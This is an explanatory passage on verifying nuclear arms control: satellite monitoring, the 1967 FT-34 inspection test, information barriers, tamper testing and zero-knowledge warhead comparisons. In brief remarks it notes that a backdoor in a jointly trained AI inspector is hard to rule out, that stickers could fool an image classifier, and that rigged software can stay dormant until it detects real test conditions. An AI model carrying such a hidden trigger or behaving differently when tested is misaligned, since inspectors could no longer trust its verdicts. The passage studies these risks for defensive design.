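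Each side therefore relies on its own intelligence again, as in 1972. It can still learn a good deal this way. In January 2025, years after the last inspection, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The assessment is less informative about small violations.

### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed a replacement three months before the treaty ended. They would keep New START's limits but verify them from orbit, with the host helping the satellites to see. They call this help "cooperative technical means." In 1972 a host had only to refrain from hiding its weapons, whereas under this plan it would have to put some of them on display. (Morić and Korda say that SALT I also provided for short-notice inspections, but the Interim Agreement contains no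 such provision.)

The two governments would begin by recommitting to the old limits, exchanging data on their weapons again, notifying each other of changes and promising not to interfere with satellites. They could do this without a formal treaty. The displays would come next:

| Object | What the host does | What the inspecting state learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos and submarine tubes | Opens the hatches the inspecting state picks, in an agreed time window | Whether a missile is inside, if the image is sharp enough | Whether the missile is a dummy |
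| Heavy bombers | Paints a code on the wings or fuselage | The type, number and base of the aircraft | The weapons inside, so each bomber counts as one warhead |
| Mobile launchers | Marks them and exposes them at their base | How many are at home | Where the rest are on patrol |
| Warheads on missiles | Uncovers the re-entry vehicles as a satellite passes | The most warheads the missile could carry | Which re-entry vehicles are decoys |
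| Warheads in storage | Locks down the site and restricts traffic | Signs that vehicles have come or gone | The number inside, and transfers of a few weapons |

The inspecting state would choose the missile at short notice, so the host would have no time to remove extra warheads. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a host could try to load missiles between passes. But loading a large Russian SS-18 takes about 12 hours and needs cranes and support vehicles, and Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone pass often enough to detect it.

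They also argue that a satellite disturbs a base less than a visiting team does, so a treaty could allow more checks, which could make cheating much easier to detect. Suppose a host has 100 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on five of them. If the inspecting state checks ten at random in a year, it has a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. If it checks thirty, the chance is 84%. These figures optimistically assume that a check always reveals extra warheads.

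Stored warheads are the hardest to monitor. For these, Morić and Korda would use synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. The satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records each echo's strength and phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. The phases from two passes match unless something on the ground has moved, so a truck that drives over sand between passes causes a mismatch along its tracks. The method is very sensitive. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving a reflector 1 millimetre towards the satellite shortens the round trip by 2 millimetres, a fifteenth of a wavelength, and shifts the phase by 24 degrees. The host could make trucks easier to detect by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, since a truck would displace either.

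In the plan, AI would analyze much of the satellite imagery. An algorithm would find, classify and count aircraft in radar images of an air base, then direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes painted on the aircraft when the sky clears. Other algorithms would compare successive radar images of storage sites and alert human analysts to unusual activity. Satellites can collect more images than people can examine, so this would make frequent monitoring practical. But AI cannot recover information that the sensor never recorded, so no algorithm can tell from an ordinary photograph whether a re-entry vehicle contains plutonium.

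Morić and Korda accept that a host could cheat on a small scale, especially by moving a few weapons at a time. They expect cheating to become riskier as its scale grows and more satellites go up, and they think a militarily important build-up would remain detectable. That is reasonable for missiles and bombers, but harder to believe for Russia's estimated 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic warheads, many of which may sit close to the units that would fire them. The plan even brings some inspectors back for storage sites. Once the two sides trust each other more, inspectors would confirm that sites declared empty were empty, and satellites would then watch for changes.

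Satellites also cannot see software. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that the three major nuclear powers are building AI into their command systems, which even the old inspections were poorly suited to monitor.

### Better monitoring as better spying

Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely, and this plan uses both. She thinks satellites help because they need no permission. A satellite checking a treaty takes the same pictures of a base that it would have taken without one, so the treaty puts the host in no new danger. Better satellites can also make later inspections less threatening, because a base's location is no longer secret once anybody can buy a picture of it.

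This reasoning covers the start of Morić and Korda's plan but not the displays. The host would normally keep an open silo or an uncovered warhead out of sight, and would expose it only because of the agreement. Vaynman's condition of demonstrable control therefore applies, so the host needs limits on collection and proof that those limits were followed.

Morić and Korda don't discuss Vaynman's argument, but they have a fairly good answer on control. The host can cover any part of a launcher that the treaty does not limit. It knows when the satellite will take images, and the satellite is hundreds of kilometres away. They say such an image could not reveal a re-entry vehicle's dimensions, construction or materials, and note that nuclear states already publish closer photographs of their own. A 1996 American government table that they reprint largely supports them. According to the table, describing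 the size and layout of nuclear weapon components takes a resolution of 3 centimetres, while the sharpest American satellites known to the public reach about 10. For missile sites, however, the figure is 30 centimetres, which commercial satellites already reach.

Satellites are less useful for showing the host that the limit on what the inspecting state sees has held, because the host doesn't know how good the other side's secret satellites are. The public learned how sharp American ones were only in August 2019, when Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch. The two sides could agree to use only commercial satellites, whose resolution is public. But in one 30-centimetre image of open submarine tubes, Morić and Korda cannot tell whether five bumps are missile canisters or protective water seals. And even if the treaty relied on commercial images, the inspecting state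 could still point a secret satellite at the same open tubes.

The plan doesn't address Vaynman's argument about AI. She worries that AI can combine a harmless-looking detail with many other sources, so that the host no longer knows what it needs to hide. For example, one reading of a bomber's painted code shows that the aircraft is at its declared base, as the treaty requires. Thousands of readings over several years might show how often each aircraft flies, how long repairs take and which units are short of working planes. A model can infer such things from the whole collection even if each image is limited in what it shows. Unlike a verdict-only AI inspector, the AI in this plan belongs to the inspecting state, which keeps all the images and can run a better model on them later. Morić and Korda do let hosts remove the markings from mobile launchers before they go on patrol, which protects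 the launchers when secrecy matters most.

Vaynman warned that a cheat could also try to fool the AI. She cites a researcher who suggested in 2019 that stickers might make a tank look like a delivery truck to an image classifier, and who said such attacks were much easier to design than to defend against. Morić and Korda consider cruder tricks, such as an inflatable missile in an empty silo, and expect inconsistencies to expose them over time. A state can also fabricate satellite images. In 1987 Moscow could dispute the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose, but a government in the same position today could also claim that the photograph was fake. Independent pictures from several companies would probably disprove that claim eventually, but perhaps too late for a quick decision.

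A suspicious host may object even to surveillance that is demonstrably controlled. The Open Skies Treaty, which came long after Eisenhower's proposal, allowed surveillance flights along observable routes with sensors that both sides had approved. American critics still complained that Russia was using the flights to study critical infrastructure, and the United States withdrew in November 2020.

Besides intrusiveness, another obstacle is disagreement over whose arsenals should be limited. Before New START expired, Putin offered to keep its numerical limits for another year. According to Kommersant, Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict its own arsenal while China was expanding. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have over 5,000 each, and it wants them to make deep cuts first. Morić and Korda's plan could spare Russia the foreign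 inspectors that Putin complained about, but it would not resolve this dispute.

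## Human inspectors in 1967, and the machines that show only pass or fail

Satellites cannot show whether a bomb casing contains a nuclear weapon. Somebody has to examine the object up close, and a weapon's design is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. In 1967 the United States tested such inspections on its own weapons, with American officers playing the foreign inspectors. The test measured how well they could tell real weapons from fakes and how many secrets they saw.

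### Field Test FT-34

The test grew out of an American offer at the Geneva disarmament talks. The United States would transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000, and each would get the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons. Project Cloud Gap had to work out how to show a rival that the weapons were real. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up the project in 1963 to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible, according to FAS's *Project CLOUD GAP*.

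The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports the results of a test in which 26 inspectors followed 72 objects through four weapons plants between June and October 1967. Forty of the objects were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. The inspectors had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days of training. They examined the objects before they were taken apart, and the burnt explosive, scrap, and recovered uranium and plutonium afterwards, but they never watched a weapon being taken apart.

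The testers varied how much the inspectors could see. Each level of access included everything allowed at the level before it:

| What inspectors could examine | Classified items revealed | Real weapons called correctly | Fakes called correctly | All calls correct | Value of the secrets (experts' score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the weapon, with markings taped over | 34 | 85% | 3% | 49% | 8.6 |
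| Also open access doors and Geiger counter readings | 41 | 90% | 40% | 68% | 18.1 |
| Also photographs, neutron counts and gamma-ray energies | 60 | 92% | 53% | 75% | 27.4 |
| Also X-ray plates | 112 | 95% | 62% | 81% | 97.2 |

An inspector who called every object real would have been right 40 times out of 72, or 56% of the time. At the lowest level of access, the real inspectors did worse than that. The percentages correspond to 72 calls at each level, so the comparison is fair. The inspectors caught one fake out of 32 and wrongly rejected six real weapons out of 40, although their instructions were to call a weapon real unless they had evidence against it. The report puts the wrong rejections down to guesswork. (It counts 720 calls in all, 478 of them correct, presumably because teams judged the same objects more than once.)

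Even with X-rays, the inspectors missed 12 of the 32 fakes. The testers had built four kinds of fake, all containing some nuclear material. The first was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in its nose, which they expected inspectors to catch with a Geiger counter and a look through the access door. They expected a mock artillery shell to fool inspectors until they could measure gamma-ray energies, and a modified bomb to fool them until they saw the X-rays. The last fake, built from the warhead section of a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, was designed to pass at every level of inspection.

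After the field test, laboratory experts judged the same objects on paper, this time with full details of what was inside, and got every one right. Some were still only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with full force, because tiny errors in dimensions can spoil a weapon. The estimated value of the secrets at this level was 445.2, more than four times the figure for X-rays.

FT-34 comes closest to measuring Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and exposure. X-rays raised the share of fakes caught from 53% to 62%, a difference of about three fakes, and more than tripled the estimated value of the secrets exposed. The inspectors were Americans with some training in American designs. Soviet inspectors might have found it harder to recognise a real American weapon, and would have learned more from seeing one.

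Many of the secrets came out by accident. Inspectors could work out the frequency of one weapon's radar fuze by measuring the antenna on the outside of the casing. They deduced the size of plutonium cores from empty shipping containers, which were unclassified as long as nobody connected them with a weapon. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and laboratory analysis revealed classified information.

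On average, inspectors recorded only 56% of the classified items they were exposed to. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, counted the items the inspectors missed. The report concluded that the inspectors' skill, rather than their methods, limited what they recorded. Better analysts could therefore have found more in the same photographs and notes.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant, with standard tools, masked casings and blended uranium, would have cut the number of classified items revealed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one. But inspectors at that level would have had little reason to believe the weapons were real, and X-ray access would still have revealed 59 classified items.

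The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff had doubted from the start that the test was worth doing. In their November 1967 memo, *Project Cloud Gap*, they reported that even a Geiger counter had revealed "extremely sensitive" design information. They saw no way to be certain a weapon was real without firing it. They also noted that the government had decided it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the promised uranium and plutonium changed hands. That decision would have made the inspectors' job easier, if they could trust the measurements of the material.

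### Rigged instruments

The inspectors checked samples of the recovered metal in the host's laboratories. The staff secretly rigged the result in 187 of the 504 operations, and the inspectors caught seven of those 187, or 4%.

The methods were fairly simple. Staff used remote control to make a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, show about 2% too much uranium-235. They added iron to samples because iron looks like uranium in one chemical test, then altered the instrument that would have revealed the iron. Most detections came from a malfunction or a slip. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that part of a spectrometer had been changed the night before. The testers then brought in three professional scientists from the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant. The scientists caught none of the 12 rigged operations they faced.

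Specialists who reviewed the results thought a host could overstate the uranium-235 by about 5% before skilled inspectors would probably notice. On a promised 60,000 kilograms, the host could keep back nearly 3,000 kilograms, enough for over a hundred weapons at the 25 kilograms each that international inspectors use as a rule of thumb. The inspectors could not rely on weighing everything either. One team's records for a batch of weapons were off by 800 pounds, which was only about 3% of the batch's weight but equal to 93% of the nuclear material recovered from it.

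The report recommended that inspectors have complete control over the laboratory. A host might accept that for ingots of blended metal, but is much less likely to let a foreign government use its own instruments on an intact warhead.

### How an information barrier works

Engineers responded with instruments that detect secret information but show inspectors almost none of it. An information barrier encloses the detector and its electronics and releases only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light, as a verdict-only AI inspector would. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the barrier as layers of hardware, software and procedure, arranged so that no single failure exposes a secret.

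The simplest version makes an attribute check, which tests whether an object has certain agreed properties. Suppose the two sides agree that a warhead must contain plutonium, that the plutonium must be weapons-grade, and that there must be at least 2 kilograms of it. The host places a closed container in front of the device, and the measurement proceeds as follows:

1. Gamma rays from the plutonium strike a germanium crystal. Each produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy.
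2. The electronics sort the pulses by size and count them. The result is a spectrum, a graph with peaks at energies that identify each isotope. Plutonium-239 has a peak at about 646 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and plutonium-240 at about 642.
3. A computer compares the peaks to find the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the ratio might have to be below 0.1. Suppose it is 0.06.
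4. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons in small bursts, and the pattern of bursts shows how much plutonium-240 there is. Suppose it is 200 grams.
5. The computer divides 200 grams by 0.06, which gives 3.3 kilograms of plutonium-239 and about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium altogether.
6. All three tests pass. A green light comes on and the device erases the data.

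A weapons designer could have learned a great deal from the spectrum. The inspector learns one bit if the machine has a single light, and at most three bits if each of the three properties has its own light. Those limits hold only if the thresholds are fixed. If inspectors could reset the mass threshold and measure again, each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow a range of 4 kilograms to about 4 grams.

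A template check compares the object with a reference item instead. The reference might be the warhead on a missile that inspectors pick at random from an operational base, on the reasoning that a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The device records that warhead's spectrum and keeps it behind the barrier as a template. When the host later presents another warhead of the same type, the device measures it in the same position and compares the two spectra channel by channel, without showing either to anyone. If they differ by no more than chance would explain, the light turns green.

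An attribute check needs no reference item, but any object containing the right plutonium will pass, including a fake. FT-34 used crude fakes of this kind. The check can also go wrong when nobody outside the host state knows what surrounds the plutonium. Shielding inside real weapons interfered with the gamma-ray instruments in 1967, and Göttsche and Kirchner (2017) were still assessing how well neutron and gamma-ray methods could characterise an object whose layout inspectors don't fully know.

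A template check is harder to fool as long as the reference item is genuine. But the template is a secret, and the two sides may have to store it for years. The host will worry about theft, while the inspecting state will worry that somebody has swapped the template for one that matches a fake. Zero-knowledge methods try to avoid the problem by never recording the secret.

### The INF Treaty, the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway Initiative

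The INF Treaty produced the first routine radiation checks on missiles that carried warheads. It banned the SS-20, which had three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, which had one. After the SS-20s were gone, SS-25s moved into some of their old bases, and American inspectors needed to know that no SS-25 canister held an SS-20. Because three warheads give off neutrons in a different pattern from one, the inspectors placed a neutron detector beside the closed canister and compared the readings with reference measurements that the two countries had made together in 1989.

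This was a rough template check without an information barrier. The Soviet Union could let inspectors see the neutron counts because a count reveals far less than a gamma-ray spectrum. But the method only had to tell two known missiles apart, and it could not have distinguished a warhead from another suitable neutron source. The inspections ended in 2001.

New START inspectors used neutron detectors mainly to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). This let the two governments avoid the hardest problem, confirming that a warhead is real, which no treaty has yet required a device to do. The approach worked well enough for treaties that limited missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest American–Soviet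 and American–Russian inspection systems, which relied mostly on satellites and simple measurements.

The Trilateral Initiative came closer. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked out how the agency could check plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. The agency employs inspectors from many countries, so it could not be allowed to see the measurements. *Information Barrier Functional Requirements* (MacArthur and Whiteson, 1998), presented at one of the initiative's workshops at an American nuclear site, set out what a barrier would have to do. The partners settled on an attribute check much like the one above, with a gamma-ray detector, a neutron counter and a few lights. They produced prototype equipment and a draft legal agreement, but neither government put any material under inspection.

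Some of the technical work continued. A Russian weapons laboratory built an attribute system called the AVNG with American support and demonstrated it in 2009. MacArthur and colleagues think the project explored some of the issues in joint development but was not truly joint. In the United States, *Functional Requirements for a Demonstration AMS/IB* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) set out requirements for a similar system, including control of stray electronic emissions, which could carry secrets through the barrier, and a way to wipe the machine clean.

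Britain and Norway began the UK–Norway Initiative in 2007 to study whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country was dismantling them. Both had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Britain was not allowed to help Norway learn how to make a weapon, even by accident. Their engineers designed an information barrier together. It used a germanium detector to check for weapons-grade plutonium and showed the result as a red or green light. In a 2009 exercise the countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector. The "weapon" was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt.

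The British–Norwegian device could confirm the type of plutonium, but not its amount or whether it was part of a warhead. The partners never used it to verify the dismantling of a real weapon under a treaty. Britain and Norway later joined Sweden and the United States in a larger partnership, which has run further exercises. Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication, the inspecting state's assurance that the device's results are accurate, an open problem.

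### Who gets it last?

The same device has to provide two assurances. The host needs certification, which is confidence that the device releases no secrets. The inspecting state needs authentication, which includes confidence that there are no "hidden features" that would let a false declaration pass (*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, 2001). In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, Marleau (2015) told a meeting in Beijing that certification and authentication apply to the whole system, not just the hardware.

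Either assurance is fairly easy to provide without the other. The host could build the device, keep it under guard and be confident that it leaks nothing, but the inspecting state would have no reason to trust the green light. If the inspecting state built it, the light would be credible, but the host might suspect a hidden transmitter. The barrier makes this worse because it also hides the evidence that would show whether a result is genuine. An inspector who sees a suspicious spectrum can ask about it, but a green light looks the same whether the device is working or rigged.

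Suppose the inspecting state examines the device and is satisfied. The host then wants to examine it in private, in case the inspecting state has added something. But the host could then add something of its own, so the inspecting state wants to look again. A set of slides by MacArthur and colleagues sums up the problem as "Who gets it last?" Whoever has the last private access can tamper with the device, and only one side can have it last.

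New START shows how much access a host expects to inspection equipment, even a simple neutron counter. If the inspecting state supplied the equipment, it had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart with inspectors present, and stored it between uses. Once a device has measured a warhead, the host may also refuse to let the inspecting state take it home for examination, fearing that traces of secret information remain in its memory.

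A state with time and money can defeat many seals. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host could get past most seals, locks and passwords unnoticed. Johnston and Warner, who tested security devices professionally, say in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) that they often found measures in nuclear safeguards that looked protective but would barely slow a serious adversary.

### Joint design, old chips and spare copies

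MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives neither side final control over the device. The two states design it together and ban any component that only one of them understands. The host then examines several finished copies in private. The inspecting state picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home, where it can cut the copy open and compare it with the agreed design. These take-home copies have never measured a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

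Suppose, for example, that there are ten copies of a device, and the inspecting state uses one and dismantles three. If the host has rigged all ten, dismantling any of them will expose it. If it has rigged only one, it will be caught only if that copy is dismantled, but there is just a 10% chance that the inspection will use that copy. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it a 13% chance of getting a rigged device into the inspection without being caught and a 53% chance of being caught. Few governments would like those odds, though they depend on dismantling always revealing the tampering.

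They also depend on nobody swapping the chosen copy afterwards. The inspection takes place on the host's territory, often in a building the host controls, so the inspecting state has to guard the device from the moment of selection. The paper acknowledges that this can be cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody has worked out the practical details very well. Random selection also can't catch a weakness in the shared design, since every copy would have it. If one side's engineers notice such a weakness and keep quiet, the comparison with the blueprint won't reveal it.

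The proposal assumes that both states are committed to the agreement. Each can veto a design it dislikes, and in a reciprocal treaty the host will later be the inspecting state, which gives it a reason to behave. This assumption is reasonable for engineers who have been told to make a treaty work, but less reassuring to a government that wants inspection because it suspects the other side of planning to cheat.

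Simpler electronics leave fewer places to hide anything. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) discusses trusted measurements of warheads, and Glaser is associated with an approach called "vintage verification". He and Moritz Kütt built a radiation detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The processor has only about 3,500 transistors, so experts can check its layout under a microscope. Chips made decades ago are also unlikely to contain sabotage meant for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet planned.

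Software needs the same treatment. Engineers recommend plain programming languages, tidy code and mathematical proofs that a program does what it should. But careful readers can miss deliberate flaws even in short programs. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write innocent-looking code that would compare a warhead's spectrum with a reference and let certain fakes pass.

These remedies only partly suit an AI inspector. Two states could jointly train a model, and copying software exactly is much easier than building identical detectors. But a large model cannot run on a 6502, and the chips that can run one have tens of billions of transistors. The model also consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a short program, which is why a backdoor is so hard to rule out.

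### Testing for tampering

An inspecting state that cannot examine everything inside a device can still check whether it behaves as it did before, usually by measuring a known radioactive source. For a warhead detector, however, a realistic source would be several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which the host would own. The host would probably also know when the test was happening, so a rigged device could give correct readings until the test ended.

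Vavrek and colleagues tried to make the test unpredictable. They borrowed the idea from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to software to see whether it crashes. Before handing over a device, the inspecting state takes a long series of measurements with randomly chosen settings and keeps the settings secret. When it gets the device back, it repeats the series. If the host has changed anything that affects the readings, some of the new results should differ from the old ones.

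Radioactive decay is random, so two honest measurements never match exactly. The test therefore has to separate chance from tampering. Each spectrum has 1,024 energy channels. If a channel recorded p counts before and p′ counts afterwards, the test calculates

(p − p′)² / (p + p′)

and averages the result over all the channels. Chance alone should give an average of about 1. For example, a channel that goes from 1,000 counts to 1,045 contributes about 1, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,100 contributes nearly 5.

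The researchers used a sodium iodide gamma-ray detector, a weak caesium source and an ordinary small computer. They then attacked their own system by replacing functions in a software library that the measurement program used. The program itself stayed the same, so a check of its code would not have detected the attack.

In the first attack, the altered library added 10% to the counts, but only between 2 and 3 p.m., when the warhead inspection was due. A host could then remove a tenth of the gamma-emitting material from each weapon and still pass. The test set the computer's clock to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third of the measurements fell within the attack period. Of 100 repeated measurements, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none on the untampered system.

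The second attack ignored the clock and adjusted the counts towards the number a genuine weapon should give. The random settings changed the counts even though the source was the same, so the malicious code kept "correcting" accurate readings. This time 70 of 100 measurements set off the alarm. But the researchers had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector drifted as conditions in the room changed. Even then, the untampered system produced what looks like one false alarm.

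These are good results against fairly simple attacks, which the researchers designed themselves. They took both series of measurements in the same place within a few hours, whereas a real device might spend weeks in another country. They also describe an attack that would be harder to catch, in which the malicious code stays dormant until it detects uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium would never trigger it. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected when a car was being tested.

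The method is also least useful for the devices that protect secrets best. Vavrek and colleagues compared whole spectra, but an information barrier typically releases between one and six bits, which gives inspectors little chance to detect a rigged device. The test also requires changing a device's settings, but designers leave out adjustable settings to make a barrier more secure.

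## Warhead checks that never record the secret

In 2014 researchers from Princeton and Microsoft proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording a secret template. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which let one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### Cups and buckets

A paper in the workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (INMM, 2014) explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, X, without telling him what X is. She fills two buckets in private and says that each contains 100 − X marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both. He could have predicted this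 result, so he learns nothing about X.

Now suppose the cups hold 40 and 43 marbles. Alice can put 60 in one bucket and 57 in the other, but Bob pairs cups with buckets at random after she has filled them, so half the time he counts 103 and 97. No other way of filling the buckets gives her better odds. If she refills them and he chooses afresh each time, she passes two rounds with probability 1/4 and 16 rounds with probability (1/2)^16, or 1 in 65,536.

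### Neutrons instead of marbles

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaced the marbles with neutrons. A beam of fast neutrons passes through a warhead and reaches a bank of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of its inside. The host prevents this by loading the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture, so that the two add up to a blank.

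The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel and can be counted later. Nobody can tell the preloaded bubbles from those made during the inspection. The tubes contain no electronics, so neither side can hide a rigged chip in them.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection would work:

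1. The two sides agree on N, the number of bubbles the beam would produce in each detector if nothing stood in the way.
2. The host makes a stock of detectors. The inspecting state chooses which ones to use and can take the rest home to test.
3. The host measures its warheads in private and preloads one set of detectors for each item. If the warhead would let through enough neutrons at some spot to make m bubbles on average, the host exposes the detector for that spot to enough neutrons to make N − m.
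4. The inspecting state names an angle for the items and an energy for the beam, and the host brings out the sets it prepared for that combination.
5. The inspecting state decides at random which set goes behind which item. One of the items is a reference warhead that it already accepts as genuine.
6. The host turns on the beam, and both sides measure its output with their own instruments.
7. Both sides count the bubbles. If every detector contains about N, the items match.
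8. The inspecting state picks some of the used detectors. The host compresses the bubbles back into droplets and exposes the detectors again to show that they work.

The random choice in step 5 does the same job as Bob's choice of bucket. Suppose a host presents nine identical fakes alongside the genuine reference. It can preload nine sets to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference, but there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the odd set ends up behind the reference. Even if the sets are mismatched, the measurement may miss it. If it does so with probability β, the host escapes with a probability of at most

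1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of items. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.19. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7%.

### Why the total does not depend on the warhead

The count must have the same average, N, and the same random scatter around it for every genuine warhead, or the inspecting state could learn something from the noise. Each neutron has a very small chance of making a bubble, independently of the others, so the number of bubbles follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean.

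The preload is Poisson with mean N − m, and the inspection adds a Poisson number with mean m. To find the probability that the total is t, add up all the ways in which k bubbles can come from the preload and t − k from the inspection:

P(t) = Σ [e^−(N−m) (N−m)^k / k!] × [e^−m m^(t−k) / (t−k)!], for k from 0 to t

The two exponentials multiply to e^−N. By the binomial theorem, the rest of the sum is ((N − m) + m)^t / t!, so

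P(t) = e^−N N^t / t!

This is a Poisson distribution with mean N, and it does not depend on m. The inspecting state could have generated the same numbers on its own computer, so it learns nothing about the shape of the warhead.

Suppose N is 5,000. Behind the dense centre of a warhead m might be 2,000, so the host preloads about 3,000 bubbles. Behind the thin edge m might be 4,200, so it preloads about 800. Both totals average 5,000 with a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. The preload has to vary randomly, as the measurement does. If the host preloaded exactly 3,000 and 800 bubbles, the standard deviations would be 45 at the centre and 65 at the edge, and an inspecting state that saw enough repeated results could tell the dense part from the thin part.

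If one detector shows only 4,700 bubbles, the shortfall of 300 is about 4.2 standard deviations. Chance would produce a shortfall that large in a given detector only about once in 100,000 tries. A design in INMM's proceedings has 367 detectors, and a genuine warhead would produce such a shortfall in at least one of them about 0.4% of the time. If N were only 1,000, the same 6% shortfall would be 60 bubbles, or 1.9 standard deviations, which is easy to mistake for chance. Catching smaller differences therefore takes a longer exposure or a stronger beam.

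### From steel cubes to plutonium

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover in place of a warhead, and measured them with seven detectors at one angle and one beam energy. For each arrangement of cubes they added up ten exposures of about four minutes, which gave an N of 1,191. They calculated how often a genuine item would, by chance, look at least as odd as the one they had measured.

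The genuine arrangement passed easily, because chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one measured 47% of the time. For three fakes, with the pattern reversed, a steel cube added or a steel cube removed, that probability was less than one in a thousand trillion. The fourth fake, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to catch, at 1.3%. A rule just strict enough to reject it would also reject about one genuine warhead in 77, unless the inspectors tested again.

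The cubes contained no nuclear material, so the experiment could not show how well the method detects a more serious kind of cheating, in which a host replaces weapons-grade plutonium with depleted uranium or plutonium from a power reactor. Fast neutrons pass through different heavy isotopes in much the same way, so the method might miss the swap.

Two methods from MIT address this problem with resonances, the sharply defined energies at which a particular isotope absorbs radiation. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, sent a beam of high-energy photons through an object and onto a foil. Uranium in the object absorbed photons at uranium's resonant energies, which left fewer to make the uranium in the foil glow. The detectors measured only the foil. The host keeps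 the foil's thickness secret, so the inspecting state can't tell whether a glow came from a thin object with a thin foil or a thick object with a thick foil. It checks only whether the reference warhead and the inspected item produce the same glow with the same foil.

The stand-in warheads were depleted uranium plates between sheets of plastic, and the hoaxes had lead in place of some or all of the uranium. After about an hour per object, the three all-lead hoaxes differed from their references by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and a half-lead hoax differed by 4.6. A genuine object differed by 1.7 when the team measured it again the next day, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm threshold of 3 would have classified all five correctly, but a threshold of 5, which would almost never reject a genuine warhead, would have missed the half-lead hoax.

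Depleted uranium is real nuclear material but not bomb fuel, and the plates were much thinner than a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could check a realistic uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, and the hardest plutonium design in about five hours. They also say the method isn't zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the foil's spectrum and might be able to work out the secret thickness by combining several of its peaks. The host could add plates of undisclosed thickness to the object, so that inspectors could work out only an upper limit on the secret thickness.

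Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, tried to combine the strengths of both approaches by using much slower neutrons. The host would remove the warhead's plutonium core and place it against a solid negative of itself, so that the two together block the beam evenly. In computer simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium at five standard deviations. A research reactor could supply that many in a fraction of a second, and a compact accelerator in about 12 seconds. These times are calculated for an idealised detector, and handling the warheads would take far longer.

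Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a method that compares two items directly. A detector sits between them inside a rotating mask. Wherever one side of the mask has a hole, the opposite side is solid, so whenever the mask covers part of the first item, it uncovers the same part of the second. If the items are identical, the count rate stays constant as the mask turns. Marleau (2025), in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*, notes that the Princeton and MIT methods still require the host to guard something physical, either the preloads or the foils. The Sandia device never contains a secret, so inspectors could examine it before and after a measurement, which would largely avoid the argument over who gets the equipment last.

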